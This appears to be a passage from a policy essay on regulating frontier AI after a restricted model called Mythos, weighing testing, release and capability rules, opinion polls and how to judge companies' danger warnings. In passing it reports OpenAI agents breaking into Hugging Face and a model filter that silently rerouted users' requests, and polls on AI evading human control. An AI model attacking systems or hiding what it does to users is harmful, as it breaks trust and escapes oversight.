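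He would start with a national law requiring developers to disclose information about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. California and New York already have such laws. He would also fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, to test models for dangers to national security. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would then audit the largest developers to check whether their claims about safeguards are true.

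Ball's objection about the range of risks partly applies to his own auditors, since they cannot know about every danger either. An auditor's mistake has smaller consequences under his plan, though, because it does not keep a product off the market. The auditors' independence is a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead such tests because developers have a reason not to look for dangers they cannot fix. They add that outsiders can be biased too, and that much of the early evidence on AI and bioweapons came from groups funded by a few organisations in the effective altruism movement.

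In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) also prefers testing models and publishing the results to making companies ask for permission. He thinks it no longer matters for policy whether Anthropic exaggerated, because Mythos has already changed the political debate. By his account, Vice President Vance worried about how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. Published test results could warn them, but they would still need the money and staff to act.

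Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the broadest case for preparing first. Their argument has four premises:

- within ten years, AI may change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did;
- nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to handle its risks and benefits;
- a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight;
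- governments need years to build competent institutions.

If these are true, they argue, governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparation. They would fund a measure even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, because it could matter so much in the other 5% of cases.

In their plan, developers would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information, such as test results and security measures, to a government office. Auditors would check whether each company's policy was adequate and whether the company followed it. The reporting burden could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

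They also want to protect employees who report a serious danger when nobody has broken the law. Releasing a model similar to Mythos without warning, they say, would probably have been legal but might have caused significant harm. California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to deal with such risks. Governments would also have to hire more experts. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as CAISI, and Winter and Bullock consider even that too little.

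Leicht and Phillips-Robins apply similar reasoning to specific dangers. They want CAISI to hire more people and prepare tests for open models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. To counter biological threats, they propose screening orders for synthetic genetic material, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. They would also plan for a shortage of computing power by keeping most new data centres in the United States and allied countries. They expect that without such preparation, officials will either clamp down hastily or have no way to act. A company that foresees a crackdown may also keep quiet about what it has found.

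Bullock (2026) argues that if rapid progress leads the public to demand regulation, companies may be better off facing a government that can regulate competently. That makes public concern, or even the prospect of it, a reason for the government to start learning how to regulate. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, argues that public anxiety does not give a president powers that Congress has withheld. He thinks only Congress can require testing before release, and he wants any such law to include regular reviews and an expiry date.

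### Concentration of power

People in both camps fear that restrictions will give a few companies and agencies too much power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limits on access leave the public with less choice and less ability to see what companies are doing. At first, Fable 5's filters passed requests flagged as possible distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch.

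Officials can misuse restrictions too. The American export order followed a public quarrel between the government and Anthropic over military use of its models, so the Stimson Center worries that governments could use safety powers to punish companies. Winter and Bullock share this worry, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complains in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that no rules described how the government could switch off such a model.

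*The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, warns that restricted release gives some countries access to powerful security tools and leaves others without them. The Stimson Center expects countries that fear losing American models to turn to Chinese ones.

The Stimson Center would put more effort into making computer systems resilient. Mythos can find flaws faster than many organisations can repair them, so the center proposes more resources for repairs and software that detects attacks by their behaviour. Yet the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. The center concedes that restricting Mythos for a time may have been right, but it expects open models to catch up within a year.

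The concentration argument applies more directly to restricted release than to a limit on training, because restricted release leaves the developer with a model that its competitors and the public cannot use. Licences to train would still give officials power over who may compete, and the cost of obtaining one would favour large companies, as Ng warns.

Leaving the decision to companies also concentrates power. No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and the company chose the first users itself. Winter and Bullock argue that private companies should not decide alone how to weigh risks and benefits for everyone. This is a reason to prefer public criteria, a right of appeal and expiry dates, whichever kind of rule a legislature chooses.

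### When a test finds danger

A test does not stop anyone from stealing or misusing a model. Londono favours CAISI's current agreements with developers, but these are voluntary, and he does not say what should happen if a company ignores a bad result. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that voluntary standards are weak because an industry group has no legal authority to make a reckless member comply.

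One reply is that a warning gives defenders time, as early access to Mythos gave Mozilla. This works when defenders can make repairs quickly and the developer waits for them. Another reply is that companies fear lawsuits, and a record of bad test results might help victims show that a company knew about the danger. But Winter and Bullock doubt that present liability law gives companies enough reason to be careful, and compensation would be little use after a catastrophe.

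Their better answer is an if-then rule, which a legislature passes now but takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might forbid the general release of any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability until its safeguards pass a separate test. Officials could then act at once, on grounds everyone knew beforehand. But a legislature that passes such a rule has gone beyond testing and adopted a release rule or a capability rule.

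If governments test first without if-then rules, an agency might discover a serious danger and have no power to act on it. The president would then be tempted to use emergency powers, which Winter and Bullock want to keep in check. They say that governments cannot wait for the danger to become obvious because institutions take years to build. Laws also take a long time, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

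Bullock tells people who want stronger rules that his plan would still be better than doing nothing. That is probably true, and someone who favours capability rules could support nearly all of it as a first step. The disagreement is over whether to legislate on the restrictions now as well. If legislators act now, they may choose the wrong trigger. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law but leaves more of the decision to unelected officials.

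## What public concern shows, and what weight it should carry

Casar and ControlAI treat public concern as authority for overruling AI companies, while Ng and Londono consider alarm a poor basis for law. They are partly arguing about different things, because public concern can serve as evidence that a danger exists or as a mandate, an instruction to lawmakers about which risks people will accept. Someone who argues that a model must be dangerous because most people fear it is using concern as evidence. The argument that a company has no right to impose a risk most people refuse relies on a mandate instead, and it can succeed even if the risk is small.

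### Concern as evidence of danger

How much concern proves depends on how likely people would be to worry if the danger were not real. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the relation:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × P(concern, if danger) ÷ P(concern, if no danger)

Suppose a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release. People hear the same announcement whether or not it is true, so the chance of widespread alarm might be 90% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Alarm would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who had given the claim a 50% chance of being true would raise that to about 53%.

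The number of people worried about a restricted model adds little evidence that it is dangerous. Agreement among a thousand people who had each tested the model would be strong evidence, but people who have all read the same announcement are repeating one claim, which is only as reliable as the company that made it.

Concern is better evidence when it comes from people who have seen the harm themselves, such as a translator who has lost clients or a family living beside a noisy data centre. The laboratory employees who spoke to Axios in November come closer to this than the public does, because they work where the unreleased models are built. They may still be wrong, but their fears are better evidence about those models than the same fears reported in an opinion poll.

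### How alarm spreads, and why some risks cause more of it

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how a belief can spread without new evidence. People are known to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Repetition makes examples easier to recall, so a much-discussed risk seems more probable. People who know little about the risk then take other people's worry as information, and their worry persuades others. Some people with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. The result is an availability cascade, in which a belief gains support mainly because people keep hearing it.

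Kuran and Sunstein's cases include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. Residents' fears grew into a national campaign and helped produce a federal law on toxic sites, although Kuran and Sunstein argue that studies did not confirm the health damage people feared. Fiction can also supply the examples. A truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* recalled the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, and added, "People relate to that".

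The theory explains how a belief spreads, but a belief that spreads this way may still be true. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger that officials have neglected. So anyone who dismisses the alarm over Mythos as a cascade still has to show that the model was less dangerous than people thought.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic examined why some risks alarm people more than others. In the surveys he described, two qualities accounted for much of the pattern in how people rated hazards: dread and how unknown the hazard seemed. People felt more dread when a hazard seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom it harmed. A hazard seemed more unknown when it was new, invisible or slow to show its effects. The more dread a hazard caused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed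 annual deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

A restricted model has both qualities, since outsiders cannot inspect or control it and its own developer warns of catastrophe. Champagne's phrase about Mythos, "the unknown, unknown", closely fits Slovic's account. People would probably find such a model alarming whether the danger was large or small, so their alarm is weak evidence of how large it is.

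Dread alone does not explain how people rank AI risks. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the more frightening outcome. AI hacking had already happened and been in the news, so evidence and repetition could both explain the difference.

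Slovic thought that lay people often lacked information but had a richer idea of risk than experts, and he did not conclude that experts should overrule them. Experts may count only expected deaths or losses, while lay people also ask whether those exposed to a risk agreed to it and whether they share in the benefits. A mountaineer and a villager living below a dam may face the same chance of death, but only the mountaineer chose it. Someone who objects more to the dam than to the climbing has made no factual error. Similarly, nobody outside Anthropic agreed to the creation of Mythos Preview. Its first users were mostly large organisations, but a small hospital that is slow to fix its software would share the danger if the model leaked.

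Public dread of a risk can reflect a lack of consent to it. This supports using concern as a mandate, because lack of consent can justify spending more to prevent a risk, but it does not make the risk more likely. Lawmakers count the same feeling twice if they raise their estimate of a disaster's probability because people dread it, and then give the disaster extra weight because the dread reflects a lack of consent.

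### What pollsters asked in 2026

Lawmakers can claim public support only for what pollsters asked about, so the wording of the questions matters. *AI Toplines* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, contains the most detailed questions. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June. The stated margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, does not cover any difference in outlook between people who join such panels and people who don't.

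Several other polls followed in September, after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown:

- Public First, working for Politico, questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries from 13 to 15 September, according to the Ukrainian outlet IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).
- YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
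- Reuters and Ipsos finished a four-day online poll of 1,277 American adults on 20 September, which The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported.
- Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The university published the results in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Egyptian news site El Balad gave the full breakdown of one question.

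The Associated Press and the research centre NORC also ran a national poll that month. The table paraphrases the main questions and lists the part of AI policy each one covers.

| Poll | Question | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, via Los Angeles Times | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly | Speed |
| Reuters/Ipsos, via The Straits Times | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | Speed |
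| Quinnipiac University Poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% in favour | Standards, with no stage specified |
| Quinnipiac, via El Balad | Should development of powerful AI pause, slow, keep its pace or speed up? | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up | Speed and capability |
| AI Policy Institute | Should government review before release be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary | Release |
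| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on building more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | Capability |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safeguards? | 21% ban, 66% safeguards | Capability and safeguards |
| Public First, via IRTAFAX | Pause work on more powerful AI, or continue? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue, depending on country | Capability |

None of these questions is about a restricted model or asks people to choose between limits on building AI and limits on releasing it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) analyses the June results and mentions Anthropic's restriction of Mythos as background, but the questions it discusses refer to advanced AI in general.

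Answers to survey questions about the speed of AI development are the hardest to turn into a rule. One person may think AI is developing too fast because an employer has forced it on the staff, and another because companies are training models they cannot control. The first might want a rule on how AI is used and the second a rule on capability, yet both would give AP-NORC the same answer. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that more preferred to slow it down, but this does not show which part of AI they wanted to slow.

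The AI Policy Institute asked more directly about a capability rule, a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research showed that such systems would be safe. Support depended heavily on the alternative. The ban was chosen by 63% of voters over no regulation, but by only 21% over safeguards. These answers are consistent, since most voters prefer safeguards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. But either side could truthfully report only the figure that helps its case. The institute reads the 63% as a rejection of having no rules more than a call for prohibition.

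Support for a pause follows a similar pattern. In every country Public First surveyed, including the United States, at least 45% of respondents preferred pausing to continuing. When Quinnipiac also offered Americans the option of slowing down, only 30% chose a pause. The polls worded their questions differently, so the added option may not explain the whole gap.

The greater support for mandatory safeguards than for the ban doesn't settle whether to regulate capability or deployment either. Companies would have to build protections into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from making bioweapons and the AI from evading human control. A legislature could apply this duty before release, or as soon as a company's own staff began using the model.

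The option labelled "no regulation" was really a minimal use rule, under which all "responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models". It won only 8% of the vote against mandatory safeguards. This suggests little public support for regulating AI solely by punishing users, but the label may have put some people off. The option also left out the product rules that Ng wants and the duties for hosts that Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

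The most popular capability rule came from a different type of question. Asked whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, 82% of respondents agreed and 8% disagreed. This rule resembles the conditions on development that Pachocki and Belfield want. But respondents saw no opposing argument, and people tend to agree with survey statements. The statement also didn't specify whether the law should enforce the condition. Another statement, which 84% accepted, combined the claim that there was "a serious risk" of losing control with the claim that Congress should deal with it. Someone who wanted Congress to act but doubted that the risk was serious could not answer accurately.

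Respondents may also be unfamiliar with the systems they are judging. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the resulting report, described public knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". This limited knowledge matters far more when people choose between technical rules than when they state how much risk they will tolerate.

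### Fear of misuse and fear of loss of control

Both Quinnipiac and CBS found that Americans worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. This gives some support to deployment rules. Anyone who wants to misuse a model first needs access to it, so vetting users or adding safeguards addresses that worry directly.

Fear of misuse can also lead someone to support a capability rule. A release rule does not stop thieves from stealing a model and misusing it, and a voter may reason that nobody can misuse a model that nobody has built. Someone who worries more about misuse can also be very worried about loss of control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and AP-NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The ranking of misuse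 above loss of control therefore gives lawmakers no reason to ignore what companies do internally.

Some questions combine the two fears. In the ABC poll, 73% rated "AI hacking secure computer systems" as a high risk, but they could have been thinking either of a criminal using Mythos or of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

Many people worry mainly about jobs. In a poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could get out of control and endanger humanity. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. A limit on models that can write exploits would do nothing for an accountant who fears redundancy, so a legislator who cites that fear in support of such a limit is relying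 on concern about a different problem.

### Whether restricted models changed opinion

If warnings about Mythos had caused the public's concern, general worry should have risen after 7 April. The best comparison comes from two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults questioned between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,320 questioned between 16 June and 19 July. Broader views of AI stayed stable between the two surveys, while opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points to 61%, according to the centre's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

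Other polls also show little change. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, the figure was 53%. In October, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity, about the same share as in August 2025. Before the Mythos announcement, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI eventually taking control of humans.

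Concern that AI is moving too fast seems to have changed little between September and March. In a survey of 6,594 people dated 11 March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, seven points fewer than AP-NORC found in September. However, 15% of Blue Rose's respondents answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC results gave a definite answer. Among people with a definite view, the share was 67% (57 ÷ 85) in March and 65% (64 ÷ 99) in September. The two pollsters used different samples, so this comparison cannot rule out a small change in either direction.

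Concern seems to have risen modestly on other questions. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, though a three-point change could be chance in polls of this size. Both increases also came after the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' calls for a slowdown, so Mythos may have had little to do with them.

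Pollsters may have missed a reaction to Mythos because they seldom asked about it. Fox News surveyed 1,001 voters from 17 to 20 April, less than two weeks after the announcement. The questions reported in its article *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* covered subjects such as privacy, jobs and the economy, but not cyberattacks.

Most of the public concern predates Anthropic's announcement in April, so critics cannot easily dismiss it as a reaction to that announcement. Earlier warnings from AI companies may have contributed, but the polls cannot separate their effect from that of job fears or personal experience. Supporters of capability rules also cannot present the polls as the public's response to restricted models. The clearest increase was in opposition to data centres, which people can see and hear and may notice in their electricity bills.

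### What the public has given lawmakers a mandate to do

The public clearly favours government oversight of AI. Across eight questions with different wordings, the AI Policy Institute found that between 59% and 78% of voters favoured federal oversight. In Navigator's poll, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more regulation. Even before Mythos, Gallup had found majority support for government regulation and for testing by independent experts.

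Polls on whom people trust with AI support third-party evaluation more directly than they support any particular limit on building or releasing models. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither major party on AI. Navigator found the most trust in independent experts outside government and industry.

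The public is less clear about what it would give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% considered safe and responsible development more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Donald Trump's voters were more divided. In the Public First poll, 44% of them supported a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. Nearly half of them thought the United States should keep its lead even at some risk.

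None of these questions named a specific trade-off. Slower progress in general is easy to accept, but a legislature would have to decide whether to accept, for example, a two-year delay in a new cancer treatment. People might still support limits in that case. But until pollsters ask about specific trade-offs, the results are better evidence that people want limits than of how strict those limits should be.

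Elections carry more authority than polls, because votes have consequences. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, concluded that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, but that the shape of that policy was unclear. Their caution is justified, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres and so grouped voters angry about electricity prices with those afraid of superintelligence. Voters were also choosing between candidates with positions on many other subjects.

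Americans seem to want both expert evidence and public values to count. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), respondents wanted policy debates to focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. A legislature could follow that division fairly closely. Through hearings and elections, it could ask the public how large a chance of a major cyberattack is too large and who should bear the cost of reducing it. It could then have independent testers determine whether a given model exceeds that limit.

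## How outsiders weigh a company's claim that its model is dangerous

When a company restricts a model, most outsiders cannot repeat the company's tests. They then have to judge the company's warning that the model is dangerous partly by what it stood to gain or lose by giving that warning.

### What a company gains and loses by warning

A claim that a model is dangerous can also advertise it. People who hear that a model can find flaws in every major operating system may conclude that it also writes excellent software. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sam Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Lusthaus (2026) observes in *Mythical Threats* that giving the model to only a few organisations added to its mystique. But Altman runs a direct competitor, OpenAI, which has since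 given a similar warning. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A company can also cite danger to hide a shortage of computing power. Serving a large model to millions of people takes a great deal of it, and danger is a more flattering reason for limiting sales than a lack of chips. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that when the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos, officials gave limited computing power as one important reason. This makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that Anthropic restricted the model in April for the same reason, though it doesn't show that it did.

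A warning may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which is Ng's complaint about licensing. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Anthropic has pursued a longer-term strategy, using its defence work, cybersecurity projects and lobbying to build a story about safety that strengthens its market position.

But a company that restricts a model also gives up sales. It may frighten customers and investors, or provoke officials, as Anthropic found when the June export order cut off access to its two strongest models. By September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models' risks were acceptable. Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware. The listing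 is weaker evidence of alarm than it sounds, because a company has a legal reason to list every risk that a disappointed shareholder might later complain about.

People who play down the danger can have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the laboratories, called the fears about unreleased models a distraction. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Other people can test that argument, which makes it more useful than the dismissal.

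Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable 5 if Mythos is so dangerous, and why it fought a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. The newsletter's answer is that the company's conduct makes economic sense. Anthropic can also reply that Fable 5 has safeguards. A company may sincerely believe its warning and still want to make money from the model, so a commercial motive does not show that the warning is false. The warning's weight as evidence depends on how often a company with a safe model would have given the same one.

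### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that people are unlikely to take unless the message it conveys is true, because they would lose too much by taking it. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI policy. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable model. Anthropic could not recover the time it lost, so the delay was more persuasive than a statement that it cared about safety. CSET adds that such signals can be noisy and may confuse some audiences.

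*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A blog post about danger is easy to fake, turning away paying customers is harder, and a promise is somewhere in between, depending on what happens to a company that breaks it. Anthropic pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had adequate safety measures, but TIME pointed out that the company judged its own compliance and would face no outside penalty for breaking the pledge except possible damage to its reputation. When Anthropic later amended a core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

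A high cost is not enough by itself. The warning has to be a worse bargain for a company with a safe model than for one with a dangerous model. Suppose that restricting a model brings publicity worth R and loses sales worth S. If the model is dangerous, restricting it also spares the company harm worth H, such as lawsuits after an attack. A company that cares only about money will restrict a safe model if R is greater than S, and a dangerous one if R + H is greater than S. Restriction therefore reveals which kind of model it has only when:

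R < S < R + H

If the publicity is worth more than the lost sales, the company restricts dangerous and safe models alike, and outsiders can't tell from its announcement which kind it has. If the lost sales are worth more than the publicity and the avoided harm together, it restricts neither. A chip shortage reduces the lost sales, because the company could not have served those customers anyway. Outsiders should therefore give a warning less weight when the company is short of chips than when it has plenty.

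### A worked example

Companies differ in their finances and scruples, so a warning usually changes the probability that a model is dangerous without settling the question. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 new frontier models are dangerous. Developers restrict 18 of the dangerous models (90%) and 24 of the 80 safe ones (30%). An independent tester then examines the restricted models with a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

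| What outsiders know | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a given model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The developer restricted the model | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| The developer restricted it and the test was positive | 14.4 | 2.4 | 86% |
| The developer restricted it and the test was negative | 3.6 | 21.6 | 14% |
| The developer did not restrict it | 2 | 56 | 3% |

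The announcement raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 43%, so the model is still more likely to be safe. A positive result from the independent test is stronger evidence, because a dangerous model is eight times as likely as a safe one to test positive but only three times as likely to be restricted.

If 20 of 100 models were dangerous, and developers restricted 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones, 18 of the 90 restricted models would be dangerous. The chance that a restricted model is dangerous would be 20%, the same as before the announcement. Lawmakers therefore need some idea of how often companies restrict safe models, but hardly anyone can estimate this because so few companies have restricted any models.

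The 86% also depends on the tester's independence. If the tester relied on the developer's own results, any mistake in those results would affect both the announcement and the test, and the true figure would be lower.

### Whether punishing warnings breeds silence

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about the models that companies do not warn about. They imagine a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model and has no legal duty to report them. After seeing the government ban access to Mythos, its executives "might think twice" about approaching officials. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the result "governance by streetlight" because officials regulate what they happen to hear about but not what developers conceal.

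In the worked example, silence is reassuring at first, because only two of the 58 models that developers leave unrestricted are dangerous. Now suppose that fear of a crackdown leads developers to warn about only 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. They then leave 86 models unrestricted, 14 of them dangerous, so the chance that an unrestricted model is dangerous rises from 3% to 16%.

Officials might not notice the change. They would receive fewer warnings, 14 in all, but six of those would be about dangerous models, so each warning would still have a 43% chance of being right.

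The example shows only that punishing warnings could be harmful. The June restrictions also barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model, yet the company announced in September that Astra had reached a critical threshold, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But outsiders can count only the warnings that companies give, and a company may find it easier to keep quiet about biology than about a cybersecurity model that dozens of software firms already use.

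The argument is convenient for developers, who would like lenient treatment when they admit a problem. But it supports imposing a legal duty to report dangerous test results rather than leaving developers alone, with penalties for concealment so that staying silent is no longer the easier choice. It also counts against rules that restrict building or releasing a model whenever its developer warns about it. Rules triggered by training compute or an outsider's test depend less on the company's willingness to speak.

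Penalizing only false warnings would have a different effect. If it cut the share of safe models that developers restrict from 30% to 10%, and they still restricted 90% of dangerous ones, a model with a warning would have a 69% chance of being dangerous. But it is hard to tell which warnings are false, as two earlier episodes show.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic text, but published only a small version. Synced (2019) attributes the decision to fears that people would use the full model to produce fake news. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, said the world needed time to prepare, according to Mint. The company published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the gaps between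 releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

Critics of the Mythos announcement cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But for the previous nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so this was weak evidence about the version that had worried OpenAI most. OpenAI was also right that people could misuse the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda.

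Mint correctly notes that developers have since built far more powerful models "without unleashing Armageddon", but OpenAI had warned about fake news, a much smaller danger.

The restriction also gained less time than the announcement implied. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged that determined people could build such models whether or not it released its own.

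The restriction was a weak signal because OpenAI was giving GPT-2 away and so lost no sales by waiting. However, the company made its reasoning unusually easy to follow. It gave the unreleased full model to four research organisations and said in August that their findings, or misuse of the version it had just published, could change its plans. Cornell University, one of the four, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version published in August scored 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

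GPT-2 gives people some reason to suspect that developers restrict models that turn out to be fairly harmless. But it is only one case, from a company that had nothing to sell at the time, so it is weak evidence of how often a company with large revenues would do the same.

### Claude Opus 4 and risks that a company cannot rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model to the public under stricter safeguards than it had used before. The company's own rules required these safeguards for any model that could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model it had not shown to be well below that threshold. Anthropic stated that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. In a passage quoted by Longterm Wiki, it said it added them because it could not clearly rule out the risk, though it had done so for every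 earlier model.

Anthropic's claim was about its own uncertainty, but people could easily take it for a claim about the model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that someone might try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but a frightened reader is more likely to remember the virus than this qualification.

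Anthropic had some evidence, but it came from trials the company ran itself. In these trials, novices tried to work out how to make a biological weapon, and biosecurity experts graded their attempts. Kaplan said that Opus 4 performed significantly better than Google search and earlier models.

Adding safeguards to Opus 4 cost Anthropic less than restricting the model would have. Anthropic kept selling the model, and the new filters, which looked for long chains of questions about weapons, were narrow enough to leave most customers unaffected. Anthropic expected the filters to raise its computing costs only moderately. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had also begun preparing the safeguards after deciding that its previous model did not need them. A company with a safe model could afford the same safeguards, so outsiders learned little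 from them about how dangerous Opus 4 was.

Caution also makes a company's warnings less informative, even if the company is completely honest. Suppose the developer in the worked example restricts every model it can't rule out as dangerous, which includes 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. The chance that a restricted model is dangerous would then be only 29%, down from 43%. But the absence of a warning would be more informative, because only 0.6% of unrestricted models would be dangerous. Treating every unconfirmed warning as a lie would punish the company for the caution that makes its unrestricted models more likely to be safe.

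Uncertainty about a model may justify filters that the company can later remove, as Anthropic said it might do with Opus 4. It is a weaker reason for a law against building such a model, because a ban would do much more harm if the fear proved wrong.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

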